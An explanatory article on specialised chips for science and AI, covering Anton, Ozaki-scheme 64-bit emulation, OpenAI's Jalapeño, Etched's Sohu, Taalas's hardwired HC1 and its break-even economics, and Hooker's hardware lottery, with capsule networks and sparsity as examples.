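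Few scientists have been able to use Anton. By 2021 The Next Platform knew of only one machine outside the laboratory, at the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center. That centre's *National Anton Resource for Biomolecular Simulation* now provides time on an Anton 3. About 40 people worked on this third version. So few sales would never have justified the cost of a new chip, but Shaw could afford it. Perez and colleagues consider Anton a spectacular success for the molecules it was designed for, but think its fixed type of force formula limited its influence on other simulations.

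The Wafer Scale Engine, which Cerebras developed mainly for AI, is a more flexible machine. It is a single chip the size of a dinner plate, with 850,000 programmable cores, each next to its own memory. *Breaking the mold*, whose authors include Cerebras employees, reports that the chip simulated 200,000 metal atoms at 1.144 million steps a second. *Breaking the Molecular Dynamics Timescale Barrier Using a Wafer-Scale System* (2024) reported an earlier experiment in which it ran 179 times as many steps a second as the supercomputer Frontier.

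The Cerebras chip's rate is slightly higher than Anton 3's, but its metal simulation was easier because the formula had no long-range electric forces. Still, the chip reached this rate without hardwired force units, so much of Anton's advantage may come from fast communication and nearby memory, which a programmable chip can also have.

### AlphaFold and the shapes of proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and their sequence largely determines its folded shape. A simulation could in principle find that shape by following the chain until it settles, but many proteins fold too slowly even for Anton, and small errors in the simulated forces can lead to the wrong shape.

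DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 instead learned from about 170,000 protein structures that scientists had worked out by experiment over several decades. It also compared each protein with related ones from other species. If two amino acids tend to change together during evolution, they are probably in contact, since a change in one has to fit the other. In a blind test in 2020, AlphaFold 2 typically placed the protein's backbone within about a tenth of a nanometre of the correct position, less than the width of an atom.

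DeepMind trained AlphaFold on 64 third-generation TPU chips in about 11 days, although these chips had no circuits for proteins or molecular forces. DeepMind later published predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins.

AlphaFold and Anton serve different purposes, so AlphaFold did not replace Anton. AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape, but not how the protein reaches it, how long that takes or how the protein moves afterwards. Anton calculates the protein's motion, usually starting from a known shape. AlphaFold therefore gives researchers many more proteins to simulate. It did overtake simulation as a way to predict shapes, by learning from experimental data rather than calculating the physics faster.

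### Learning how proteins move

Since then, researchers have trained neural networks on how proteins move. Microsoft's BioEmu, published in *Science* in 2025, runs on one GPU and generates thousands of shapes an hour for a protein, in roughly the proportions in which they would occur. Its developers trained it on known structures, measurements of protein stability and more than 200 milliseconds of simulation. At its speed on the 23,558-atom test, a single RTX 4090 would need about 300 years to simulate that much.

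BioEmu can estimate how often a protein is open or closed, but not how long it takes to switch, because it generates each shape independently. ConfRover (2025) instead generates shapes in time order, one frame at a time, and its successor, STAR-MD (2026), extends the method to microseconds of motion.

These models can replace some simulations, especially when a researcher wants only a range of likely shapes. But much of their training data comes from simulations, so they reproduce errors in the simulations' force formulas unless experimental data correct them. An unusual protein or a new drug molecule may also behave unlike anything in the training data. Long simulations, like those from Anton, remain useful for checking the models' predictions.

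### Less hardware for 64-bit arithmetic

Most scientific programs run on general-purpose supercomputers, whose GPUs now come from companies that earn far more from AI than from science. Multiplying two 64-bit numbers involves 53 × 53 = 2,809 pairs of bits, compared with four pairs for Nvidia's 4-bit numbers, so removing 64-bit circuits leaves room for much more AI arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, can do 67 trillion 64-bit operations a second when multiplying matrices. The B200 can do about 40 trillion, and the B300, from 2025, little more than 1 trillion. Rubin's 64-bit circuits can do 33 trillion, about half as many as the H100.

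Nvidia's alternative is emulation, which builds 64-bit results from many low-precision operations. The main method is the Ozaki scheme, which the Japanese mathematician Katsuhisa Ozaki and colleagues published in 2012. Suppose a chip can multiply only two-digit numbers and a program needs 1,234 × 5,678. The program splits the first number into 12 and 34 and the second into 56 and 78, then multiplies each part of one by each part of the other:

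12 × 56 = 672  
12 × 78 = 936  
34 × 56 = 1,904  
34 × 78 = 2,652

It then shifts the results to their proper places and adds them:

672 × 10,000 + (936 + 1,904) × 100 + 2,652 = 7,006,652

The answer is exact. To multiply two matrices, the program splits every entry in the same way, does four low-precision matrix multiplications and combines the results. With 8-bit whole numbers, a 64-bit number needs about eight parts, so the program does up to 64 multiplications. Programs usually skip those that affect only the last digits, leaving about 36.

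A newer version, Ozaki scheme II, needs only about 15 because it works with remainders. To multiply 23 by 17, for example, a program can divide both numbers by 7, 11 and 13 and keep only the remainders. For 7, these are 2 and 3, whose product is 6. For 11, they are 1 and 6, whose product is 6. For 13, they are 10 and 4, whose product, 40, leaves a remainder of 1. The only number from 0 to 1,000 with the remainders 6, 6 and 1 is 391, the correct answer.

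Ozaki, Yuki Uchino and Toshiyuki Imamura tested this version in 2025. On Nvidia's GH200, which contains an H100-generation GPU, it reached 57 to 80 trillion operations a second, and its top speed exceeded that of the chip's own 64-bit circuits. On an RTX 4090, whose 64-bit circuits peak at 1.3 trillion, it reached 7 to 10 trillion.

The scheme has to change as AI chips change. *DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic* (2025) adapted it to 8-bit floating-point numbers because chipmakers were giving less attention to 8-bit integers. *DGEMM with Ozaki Scheme I/II on FP4 Tensor Cores* (2026) adapts it to 4-bit floating-point numbers.

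### Scientists' objections

Emulation can lose accuracy when a matrix contains both very large and very small numbers. The entries in a row share one scale, so their digits have to line up. A row containing 5,000 and 0.1234 needs eight digits, although neither number has more than four. Nvidia's software checks the range first and, if necessary, adds more parts or uses the 64-bit circuits. In 2025 Nvidia's engineers reported that emulation with these checks was 2.3 times as fast as 64-bit hardware on the GB200 and 13.2 times as fast on the RTX Pro 6000, a workstation card with few 64-bit circuits. The checks added less than 10% to the running time.

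Nicholas Malaya, a researcher at Nvidia's competitor AMD, told The Register in January 2026 that emulating 64-bit arithmetic worked well on some benchmarks but was less clearly useful for real physical simulations. Emulation can treat special values such as infinity differently from standard arithmetic, and it needs extra memory to store the parts it splits each number into. More importantly, it speeds up only matrix multiplication, which many scientific programs hardly use. AMD has designed a separate chip, the MI430X, for customers who want full 64-bit hardware.

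The loss of 64-bit circuits will not slow some programs, even though they cannot use emulation. Programs like HPCG spend most of their time waiting for memory and do only about one operation for every six bytes they fetch. Rubin can fetch 22 trillion bytes per second, so such a program could use fewer than 4 trillion of Rubin's 33 trillion 64-bit operations per second. On the B300, which fetches 8 trillion bytes per second, the same program would need nearly all the 64-bit arithmetic available. The loss could most slow programs that do a lot of 64-bit arithmetic on data already in the chip but cannot express it as matrix multiplication.

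### Competition for chips and new uses for them

Scientists also compete with AI companies for hardware. Xinhua reports that only 27 of the 500 machines on the November 2026 list were new, the fewest in the list's history. In *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, Shilov (2026) links this to demand from AI data centres. The count is only indirect evidence of a shortage, because owners may keep machines longer for other reasons and many large AI systems never appear on the list.

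But AI spending also gives scientists chips that they could not have paid to develop. Some calculations can use the low-precision circuits without emulation. In *Breaking the Exascale Barrier for the Electronic Structure Problem*, Schade, Kenter and colleagues (2022) used 4,400 Nvidia A100 GPUs to calculate how electrons behave in virus proteins, in systems of up to 83 million atoms. They rearranged the method to suit matrix multiplication and reached 1.1 exaflops, about 80% of the chips' peak, in mixed 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic.

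Whether AI chips help or hinder a scientist therefore depends partly on whether someone can rewrite the calculation to suit the chips. The effort to do so may also change which questions scientists study. Perez and colleagues note that GPUs encouraged the use of neural networks to calculate the forces between atoms. These networks made simulations more accurate, which could help with errors like those Anton exposed, but they did not solve the problem of simulating longer times.

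## Chips built for one architecture or one model

GPUs and TPUs can train and run almost any kind of neural network. Several companies now design chips that are less flexible because they only have to run trained language models. OpenAI's Jalapeño is for language models in general, Etched's Sohu is for transformers, and each Taalas chip is for a single model.

### OpenAI's Jalapeño

In June, OpenAI and the chipmaker Broadcom unveiled Jalapeño, a chip designed from scratch for inference (OpenAI, 2026). According to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026), OpenAI does not plan to sell the chip because it needs all the chips it can get.

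Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. A chip can process all the tokens of a prompt together, which mainly requires fast arithmetic. It generates the answer one token at a time, and for each token it has to fetch the model's weights again, along with stored data about the text so far, so this stage requires fast memory.

OpenAI gave Jalapeño's specifications in August at Hot Chips, a conference for chip designers. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* lists 216 gigabytes of memory, which the chip can read at 15.4 trillion bytes a second, and a peak speed of 13,400 trillion operations a second with 4-bit numbers. To reach that peak, Jalapeño has to do about 870 operations for every byte it reads, compared with about 1,600 for Nvidia's Rubin. It therefore leaves less of its arithmetic capacity unused when a model is writing answers.

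Jalapeño has 64 slices, each with its own share of the chip's memory. Programmers can place weights and stored text next to the circuits that will use them, which avoids slow transfers through a shared memory system. Like the TPU, Jalapeño multiplies matrices in a systolic array, but it can also work on smaller blocks, so narrow layers leave fewer of the array's cells idle.

These choices suit language models without tying the chip to any particular one. Shan, Xie and Nanos (*OpenAI Jalapeño*, 2026) describe the chip as a general inference chip and reject press reports that it is specialised for OpenAI's own models. OpenAI's engineers also showed them the video game Doom running on it at 36 frames a second.

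OpenAI also decided against using separate groups of chips for reading prompts and writing answers. Splitting the work this way often makes GPUs more efficient, but the balance between the two jobs shifts during the day and as people find new uses for AI. If too many prompts arrive at once, the chips reserved for answers sit idle.

### How much faster it is

OpenAI tested Jalapeño on three publicly available models, with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. The table, from OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), compares it with Nvidia's GB200 and GB300, the generation before Rubin.

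| Model | Nvidia system | Jalapeño's advantage in peak work per watt | Shortest time for a request, Jalapeño and Nvidia | Most tokens a second for one user, Jalapeño and Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 1.9 times | 1.03 and 1.80 seconds | 1,459 and 535 |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 1.7 times | 1.65 and 5.99 seconds | 700 and 169 |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 1.5 times | 1.56 and 5.31 seconds | 694 and 182 |

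Jalapeño's advantage in total work holds per watt but not per chip. OpenAI compared the chips by rated power, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño and 1,400 for the GB300. On DeepSeek R1, the results work out to about 13,700 tokens a second, including prompt tokens, for each Jalapeño chip and 16,500 for each GB300. Measuring by power still makes sense for OpenAI, because electricity limits its data centres more than money or floor space does.

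OpenAI also reports that Jalapeño did 104 times as much work per kilowatt as the GB300 on DeepSeek R1 when each user received 169 tokens a second. The GB300 reaches that speed, its maximum, only by devoting a group of chips to a single user. The ratio matters to someone who needs answers that fast but is a poor guide to ordinary use.

Shan and colleagues watched some of the tests in OpenAI's laboratory, but OpenAI supplied the figures. They consider Rubin the fairer comparison because it uses the same new type of memory as Jalapeño. In their comparison, Jalapeño did more work per megawatt than Rubin had in tests published in July, and cost about the same per token. Rubin used speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens and the large model checks them together. Jalapeño did not use this technique, which can cut the cost per token by a factor of three to five.

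Software for both chips was still immature, and the tests used single prompts, which are easier to handle than the long exchanges of AI agents. Some of Jalapeño's cost advantage comes from Broadcom taking a smaller profit margin than Nvidia.

### AI's part in the design

OpenAI used AI to help design its Jalapeño chip, and says the work took nine months from initial design to tape-out, when designers send the finished plans to the factory. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months, starting when OpenAI began hiring the team in mid-2024. Google designed, built and installed its first TPU in 15 months without AI help, although that chip was much simpler. The schedule alone therefore does not show how much time AI saved.

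OpenAI's models helped the engineers explore and check designs. They also improved the arithmetic circuits, which OpenAI says reduced the area of the matrix units by 10% and the vector units by 8%. Savings of this size are useful because the designers can fill the space with more arithmetic circuits, but they would not make up for a poor design.

AI may make more difference to the software. Every new family of models needs its own kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation efficiently on a particular chip. Some of Jalapeño's kernels are as long as 3,000 lines. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to get the three public models running fast within two months, although none had been in its original plans. DeepSeek R1 uses an unusual form of attention, the step in which a transformer compares each token with others. OpenAI had no kernel for it, and Codex wrote one without help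 from the company's kernel engineers. For selected parts of GPT-OSS, AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as kernels written by human experts.

Thompson and Spanuth's model includes the cost of rewriting software for a specialised chip. If AI can do most of this work, a company can afford a specialised chip at lower volumes, and moving its programs to the next chip will also cost less.

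### Etched and the transformer

Etched, an American startup, announced Sohu in June 2024 as a chip that could run only transformers, not convolutional or recurrent networks. Etched estimated that only 3.3% of the transistors in Nvidia's H100 multiply matrices, and argued that a chip that didn't have to run other programs could use far more of its transistors for this. The possible gain is smaller than that percentage suggests, because many of the H100's other transistors store and move data, which a transformer chip must also do.

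Etched claimed that a server with eight Sohu chips would replace 160 H100 GPUs and process more than 500,000 tokens a second with Llama 70B, a model with 70 billion weights. Each token requires about two operations per weight, or 140 billion, so each chip would have to do about 8,750 trillion operations a second. The H100's peak is 1,979 trillion with 8-bit numbers. Etched also expected Sohu to reach over 90% utilisation, the share of peak speed that a real program achieves, compared with about 30% for a GPU.

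Etched's figures for Sohu were its own, and customers could not yet use the chip. The test also favoured Sohu because the prompts were 16 times as long as the answers, so most of the work was arithmetic rather than fetching weights. Shan and colleagues' 2026 tests covered chips from Nvidia, AMD and Google but not Etched, so they do not show whether Sohu can do what Etched claimed.

Shan and colleagues note that Etched's chips have very large systolic arrays. Many cells in such arrays do nothing unless the chip processes requests in large groups or the model's layers have dimensions that divide exactly into blocks. Google's engineers found the same problem when they considered a larger array for the first TPU.

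The transformer has also changed since 2024. Many models now send each token through only a few of their many sets of weights, and developers keep inventing forms of attention that need less computation or memory. Etched's chip could therefore fail even if transformers remain dominant, because newer ones may need operations that its circuits do badly.

### Taalas and the single model

In February 2026, the Toronto company Taalas released the HC1, a chip with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B built in. It produces about 17,000 tokens a second for one user. *The path to ubiquitous AI*, by Taalas co-founder Ljubisa Bajic, explains that the company puts the weights and the arithmetic in the same place instead of keeping the weights in separate memory chips.

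Llama 3.1 8B has 8 billion weights, which take up 4 billion bytes at 4 bits each. Nvidia's Rubin can fetch 22 trillion bytes a second, enough to read all the weights 5,500 times. If a single Rubin produces one token per reading, it can give one user at most 5,500 tokens a second, however fast its arithmetic is. The HC1 has no such limit because it never fetches the weights.

The HC1's weights fit on the chip because they are in read-only memory, whose contents the factory sets by the pattern of the chip's layers. Ordinary on-chip memory usually needs six transistors for each bit, so 8 billion weights of 3 bits each would take 144 billion transistors, more than the 53 billion that Taalas says the whole chip has.

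CBINEWS's *AMD收购Taalas* (2026), a Chinese trade report, repeats Taalas's claim that the HC1 is 73 times as fast as Nvidia's H200 and uses a tenth of the power. Futurum's *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization* gives the HC1's power as about 200 watts, also from Taalas. The speeds are for a single user. A GPU can serve many users at once and use each weight it loads for all of them, so the gap in total output is much smaller.

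Taalas measured its own chip, the HC1, and the Nvidia chips, while the independent firm Artificial Analysis measured the chips of three other competitors, including Cerebras. Anyone could check the HC1's speed through a public demonstration. Willison (2026), in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, found it so fast that a video would have looked like a screenshot. Outsiders cannot check the chip's power use and cost as easily.

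To reach this speed, Taalas stored the weights in a mixture of 3-bit and 6-bit numbers, and Bajic acknowledges that the model's answers are somewhat worse than on a GPU. The next version of the hardware, the HC2, uses standard 4-bit numbers.

### What a hardwired model can still learn

Taalas's customers can change how much text the model takes into account, and they can adjust its behaviour with low-rank adapters. Suppose one layer multiplies its input *x* by a fixed table of weights *W*, with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. An adapter adds a correction from two much smaller tables, *A* and *B*:

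*y* = *Wx* + *B*(*Ax*)

If *A* has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, and *B* has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, together they contain 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in *W*. A customer can train these numbers on other hardware and load them into the chip. This is often enough to teach a model a style or a specialised task, but is unlikely to turn a weak model into a strong one. Deep Blue's team could similarly adjust its chip's scoring without adding new features.

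Each new model requires a new chip, though CBINEWS reports that only two of the HC1's more than 100 layers have to change. Bajic says Taalas can turn a new model into hardware in two months, whereas CBINEWS describes two months as the time to tape-out, when the finished design is sent for manufacturing. Llama 3.1 8B, the model built into the HC1, was already 19 months old when the chip appeared, but Taalas had to develop its whole method during that time.

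Large models are harder to hardwire. CBINEWS reports that the HC2 is for models of about 20 billion weights. If that is what one chip can hold, a model with a trillion weights would need about 50 chips, each with a different pattern.

AMD agreed to buy Taalas in August 2026 and completed the purchase in November. The Korean report *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* (박, 2026) puts the price at about $2.9 billion, of which up to $1.4 billion is conditional. AMD (2026) plans to build systems that combine Taalas's technology with its own GPUs. In such a system, a hardwired model could draft tokens and a larger model on a GPU could check them. Shan and colleagues warn that putting the two models on different chips can use up the time that drafting saves.

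### When a hardwired chip pays for itself

A hardwired chip becomes worthless when nobody wants its model any more, whereas a GPU can load the next one. The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* reports that in February 2026 Cerebras charged 10 cents per million tokens for Llama 3.1 8B. If a company pays this price now, and electricity and other running costs for a hardwired chip come to 1 cent per million tokens, switching to the chip would save it 9 cents per million tokens, before counting the price of the chip.

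A chip that produces 17,000 tokens a second and is busy half the time delivers about 730 million tokens a day, which saves $66. Suppose also that each chip costs $5,000, including its share of a server, and that preparing the design for a new model costs $10 million. These two figures are guesses, though Taalas spent $30 million on developing its first product. The number of chips needed to break even is

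*N* = *F* / (*st* − *c*)

where *F* is the $10 million, *s* is the daily saving per chip, *t* is the number of days in service and *c* is the price of the chip. The table assumes that the chips go into service two months after the model appears and that a query uses 1,000 tokens.

| Model replaced after | Time in service | Saving per chip, minus its price | Chips needed | Queries a day needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
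| 24 months | 22 months | $39,000 | 255 | 190 million |
| 12 months | 10 months | $15,000 | 660 | 490 million |
| 6 months | 4 months | $3,000 | 3,300 | 2.4 billion |
| 3 months | 1 month | −$3,000 | Never breaks even | Never breaks even |

Chips built for a single model need a large service to recover their cost if the model lasts two years. If it lasts six months, they need about as many queries as ChatGPT received from all its users in mid-2025. If it lasts less than about four and a half months, no number of queries is enough, because each chip goes out of use before it has earned back its own price.

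Delays have a similar effect. If the chips took six months to arrive instead of two, a model replaced after a year would need about a billion queries a day. Cheaper competition matters too, as it did for the Lisp machines. If other companies cut their price to 5 cents, a chip would take 170 days to pay for itself instead of 76.

The useful life of a model is the most uncertain number. Leading developers release new models every few months, but customers do not always switch. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* points out that businesses often build their software around a specific model and want it to remain available. An old model may also be good enough for sorting emails or translating product descriptions long after better ones exist. Hardwired chips are better suited to this kind of work than to the hardest tasks, for which people tend to want the newest model.

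### Why training needs more flexible chips

Inference repeats the same calculation billions of times with the same weights, and it usually tolerates low precision. Training changes the weights at every step, which is impossible if they are fixed in the chip's circuitry. Training also has to store each layer's results for backpropagation.

Jalapeño could in principle do this, but its designers did not build it for training. It runs a quarter as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 4-bit numbers, and Tom's Hardware doubts that its 4-bit format is precise enough for training. Nvidia's researchers have trained a model mostly in another 4-bit format, which may weaken that objection. For now, OpenAI still trains its models on hardware from Nvidia and others.

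Researchers need even more freedom, so Amazon's Trainium suited them less well than it suited people running finished models. OpenAI's experience with Codex suggests AI could narrow this gap by writing kernels for experimental designs as well.

Training and inference have also become harder to separate, because many models now learn from practice attempts, and generating those attempts is inference. A chip like Jalapeño could generate them, since it can load new weights after each round of training. A Taalas chip would be unsuitable for this because it would keep generating attempts from the old model.

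### Longer reasoning and fixed designs

Fast inference can make a model more capable without changing it. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. At the speeds in OpenAI's tests, a chain of 20,000 tokens from DeepSeek R1 would take two minutes on the GB300 and half a minute on Jalapeño. A user is more likely to wait half a minute than two, and an agent that reasons many times in a row saves time at every step.

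A model can also try a problem repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, 20 attempts give an 88% chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>). This helps only if the model sometimes finds the correct answer and something, such as a proof checker or software tests, can identify it. A small hardwired model may therefore be less useful than its speed suggests, since a larger model might succeed on the first attempt.

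Lower energy use also lets more people use AI. A data centre with a fixed power supply could handle 50% to 90% more work with Jalapeño than with the Nvidia systems in the table, if OpenAI's results hold in ordinary service.

A hardwired model keeps its general abilities but does not learn from the people who use it. Most models on GPUs do not learn from users between updates either, but their owners can replace the weights in minutes if they find a dangerous fault or train a better version. The owner of a hardwired chip can add an adapter, filter the answers or supply recent documents with each question, but has to buy new chips to make any other change.

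The strongest objection to these chips is that they could discourage companies from adopting better architectures. If transformers run ten times more cheaply on special hardware, a new architecture that needs half as much arithmetic will still cost five times as much to run on a GPU. A company with thousands of transformer chips would have little reason to switch, even if the new architecture would be the better choice on hardware designed for it. This is another case of the hardware lottery. Jalapeño carries less of this risk than Sohu or the HC1 because it can run other kinds of program.

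Faster chip design could shorten the wait for suitable hardware, but a finished design still has to be manufactured. OpenAI began hiring Jalapeño's team in mid-2024 and sent the design to the factory in November 2025. Shan and colleagues expect most of the production to come at the end of 2027.

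## Ideas that today's AI chips run badly

A chip that does one kind of calculation very quickly puts every other kind at a disadvantage. Etched's transformer-only chip is an extreme case, but GPUs and TPUs also suit some ideas much better than others. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker argued that ideas in AI research have often succeeded because they suited the available hardware and software, not because they were better than the alternatives.

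### Hooker's argument

Hooker starts from what she calls the Anna Karenina principle, after Tolstoy's remark that happy families are all alike. Under this principle, a new idea fails if any one of many necessary conditions is missing. A good algorithm therefore fails on the wrong machine, and people can easily misjudge whether the algorithm or the machine was at fault. Charles Babbage designed a programmable computer in 1837 but could not get parts made precisely enough, and engineers rediscovered its main principles a century later.

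Her most important example is the neural network. By her account, researchers had invented backpropagation by 1963 and combined it with convolutional networks by 1989, but the field accepted deep networks only about three decades later. She mainly blames the CPU, which had to move data through a single channel to memory and was badly suited to multiplying matrices. Software added to the problem, because Lisp and Prolog were good for symbolic programs, while neural network researchers mostly had to write in low-level languages such as C++.

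Hooker then warns that the lottery is becoming harsher. While CPUs were improving quickly, every program benefited, but now the gains go mostly to the operations that chip designers choose. A new chip costs $30 million to $80 million to develop and pays off only if its intended use lasts more than three years. Designers therefore choose operations that commercial models already need, and a researcher who needs a different operation falls further behind with each generation of chips.

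She thinks there may be routes to intelligence other than deep networks, because brains learn from far fewer labelled examples, adjust their connections locally and keep old skills while learning new ones. She does not claim that deep networks are a dead end. How worrying specialised chips are depends on whether the next advances come from larger neural networks or from something else.

### Were the machines unsuitable or just slow?

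Some of Hooker's history is too simple. She lists the Ring Array Processor of 1989 and the Connection Machine among computers designed for logic programming, but engineers in Berkeley built the Ring Array Processor for neural networks, and researchers trained a network on the Connection Machine in 1987. Bell Labs' ANNA and Adaptive Solutions' CNAPS gave a few laboratories hardware that suited neural networks very well.

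That hardware was still far too slow for later networks such as AlexNet. Four CNAPS chips could do about 13 billion operations a second at their peak, while AlexNet's two graphics cards could do 3.2 trillion. At those speeds, AlexNet's six-day training run would have taken about four years on the CNAPS system, even if the network had fitted in its memory. The main obstacle in the early 1990s was therefore the small number of transistors on any chip, which a better choice of chip could not have overcome.

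A lack of data and a lack of good training methods are other explanations for the delay. A 2010 experiment helps to separate their effects from that of hardware. Dan Cireșan and colleagues in Switzerland used graphics cards to train ordinary multilayer networks with plain backpropagation. They trained the networks on a set of handwritten digits that had been available since the 1990s, adding distorted copies of the digits. The error rate fell to 0.35%, a record at the time. The data and the method were old, so most of the improvement came from the speed of the hardware.

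Machine translation is another test, because it had plenty of text. Saphra, Cho and colleagues (*First Tragedy, then Parse*, 2023) recall that Google trained a non-neural language model for translation on 2 trillion tokens in 2007. Researchers had put a neural language model into a translation system by 2006, but the idea caught on only in 2014. Another idea, using one network to process a sentence and a second to produce the translation, dates from 1997 and returned in 2013. Saphra and colleagues credit GPUs with reviving both ideas. Google Translate switched to neural networks in 2016.

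For photographs, however, lack of data was also an obstacle. The ImageNet collection appeared in 2009, and a network as large as AlexNet would have memorised most earlier collections instead of learning from them. Training methods were another obstacle, because the signal that corrects the weights tends to fade as it passes back through many layers, and researchers found good remedies only around 2010. They found them partly by running many experiments, which faster hardware made possible, so the progress in training methods was itself partly due to hardware. The wrong kind of chip did delay neural networks, but probably by much less than three decades.

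### Capsule networks

Hooker's main modern example is the capsule network, which Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton introduced in 2017. An ordinary convolutional network can recognise a nose, a mouth and two eyes but may not adequately account for how they fit together. A capsule is a small group of numbers that describes one object or part. The numbers form a vector whose length indicates how likely the object or part is to be present, and whose direction describes properties such as position and angle.

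Each capsule in one layer predicts what every capsule in the next layer should look like. If the nose and the mouth predict the same face, the face capsule becomes active. The network finds such agreement by repeating a short procedure:

û<sub>*ij*</sub> = *W*<sub>*ij*</sub>*u*<sub>*i*</sub>  
*v*<sub>*j*</sub> = squash(Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *c*<sub>*ij*</sub>û<sub>*ij*</sub>)  
*b*<sub>*ij*</sub> ← *b*<sub>*ij*</sub> + *v*<sub>*j*</sub> · û<sub>*ij*</sub>

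The first line turns part *i* into a vote, û<sub>*ij*</sub>, about object *j*. The second adds up the votes, weighted by the coefficients *c*<sub>*ij*</sub>, and squashes the length of the result to below 1. The third raises the score of each vote that agrees with the result, and the scores determine the coefficients for the next round. The network usually runs three rounds.

Paul Barham and Michael Isard of Google tried to run a convolutional version of this design. According to the survey *Learning with Capsules* (2022), it needed about a quarter of the arithmetic operations and a sixteenth of the weights of a comparable convolutional network. It was still significantly slower and ran out of memory at much smaller sizes.

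Barham and Isard (2019), in *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut*, traced much of the problem to software. PyTorch and TensorFlow, a similar tool, relied on a small set of kernels that experts had tuned by hand. The fastest way to run capsules was to assemble them from these kernels, which meant copying and rearranging about 100 times more data than necessary. Programs that generate new kernels automatically were a poor substitute. After an hour's search, the kernel generated for an ordinary convolution was still eight times too slow. One of these programs beat a hand-tuned capsule kernel after about 17 minutes, but a complete network needs many kernels.

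GPUs were also a poor fit for capsule networks. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Enabling Highly Efficient Capsule Networks Processing Through A PIM-Based Architecture Design*, measured 12 of these networks on Nvidia GPUs. The rounds of voting took about 75% of the running time. During voting, the arithmetic units were 39% busy, while the circuits that load and store data were 86% busy.

In the original network for handwritten digits, each of the 1,152 capsules in one layer sends a vote of 16 numbers to each of the 10 capsules in the next, so one image produces 184,320 numbers. At 32 bits per number, the votes for a group of 100 images take up about 74 megabytes. The P100 GPU in the tests had about 5 megabytes of on-chip storage, so it had to fetch the votes from slower memory in every round. Grouping images does not reduce this traffic, because every image has its own votes. The processors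 also had to wait for one another whenever they added votes together.

*CapsAcc* (2018) reports a different bottleneck. On the GPU tested, the final capsule layer was about ten times slower than the layers before it, but the slowest step was squashing, not memory access. Under either explanation, the work did not consist of large matrix multiplications.

Special hardware for capsules gives a rare indication of how they might have done on chips that suited them. Zhang and colleagues designed a system that did the voting inside the memory chips, and estimated that it would be 2.44 times as fast as a GPU. *Shifting Capsule Networks from the Cloud to the Deep Edge* (2021) mentions another design that was six times as fast as an Nvidia GTX 1070. These gains would have helped, but they are small compared with the difference between a CNAPS system and AlexNet's graphics cards.

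Capsule networks also had faults that faster chips could not fix. Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (*Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, 2023) trained 121 versions on small images, where computing power was not a serious limit. The networks did not learn to build objects out of parts, and the votes followed nearly the same routes whatever the image showed. In a typical network with 16 capsules per layer, only about six were still active in the fourth layer, because the training signal had faded and the others had stopped learning. The best capsule network on ImageNet reached 60% accuracy in 2019, about the same as AlexNet in 2012.

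GPU memory is now about 11 times as fast as the P100's, more than enough to make up for the old handicap, but capsules have not come back into use. The test is imperfect because competing designs have gained at least as much, but experiments that were too slow in 2019 no longer are. Part of the idea may have survived in another form. *Learning with Capsules* points out that a transformer's attention also compares lists of numbers to see how well they agree. Attention makes these comparisons with large matrix multiplications.

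### Why skipping zeros may save no time

Unstructured sparsity is a more promising candidate for an idea that lost the hardware lottery. Developers can often set half of a trained model's weights to zero with little loss of quality, if they can choose the least useful weights anywhere in the model. Multiplying by zero adds nothing to the result, so the model should need only half the multiplications.

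A matrix unit multiplies whole blocks of numbers and takes just as long when half of them are zero. To skip the zeros, a chip has to store the positions of the remaining weights, fetch the matching inputs from scattered addresses, and balance the work between rows with different numbers of nonzero weights. A GPU can do this on its ordinary arithmetic circuits, but on Nvidia's H100 these run at only about 7% of the speed of 16-bit matrix multiplication. Even if skipping the zeros added no extra work, it would save time only when fewer than about 7% of the weights were nonzero.

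In practice, the threshold is lower still. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models trained with very few non-zero weights to make them easier to understand. It reports that the chip's ordinary circuits were faster only when less than 1% of the weights were non-zero.

Another approach uses sparsity to reduce memory traffic instead of multiplications. *Unified Static-Dynamic Pruning for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) describes Flash-LLM, which fetches the weights in compressed form, restores the zeros on the chip and multiplies everything, including the zeros. This can help when a model is generating text, because fetching weights is then the slowest step. If half of a model's 16-bit weights are zero, storing only the nonzero ones takes an average of 8 bits per weight, plus 1 bit to mark each position, which cuts the traffic by 44%. With 4-bit weights,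 the same method needs 3 bits instead of 4 and saves only 25%. Low precision, which suits the chips, has therefore removed much of the benefit of sparsity.

Since 2020, Nvidia's GPUs have also had circuits that double the speed of matrix multiplication if exactly two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. This pattern is regular enough for the hardware to use, but it may force developers to remove useful weights. *SlideSparse* (2026) reports that imposing the pattern on a Qwen3 model reduced its accuracy on reasoning tasks to 15.3%. Removing two of every eight weights left the accuracy at 51.6%, close to the full model's, but the GPUs have no circuits for that pattern.

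SlideSparse gets round this by spreading each block of eight weights over three overlapping groups of four, with two non-zero weights in each. The chip must then process 12 positions instead of 8, but it does so at double speed, which makes the multiplication up to 1.33 times as fast. In the tests for *SpenseGPT* (2026), the extra work of rearranging the data cancelled this gain. SpenseGPT's own mixture of sparse and full blocks made models generate text up to 1.2 times as fast.

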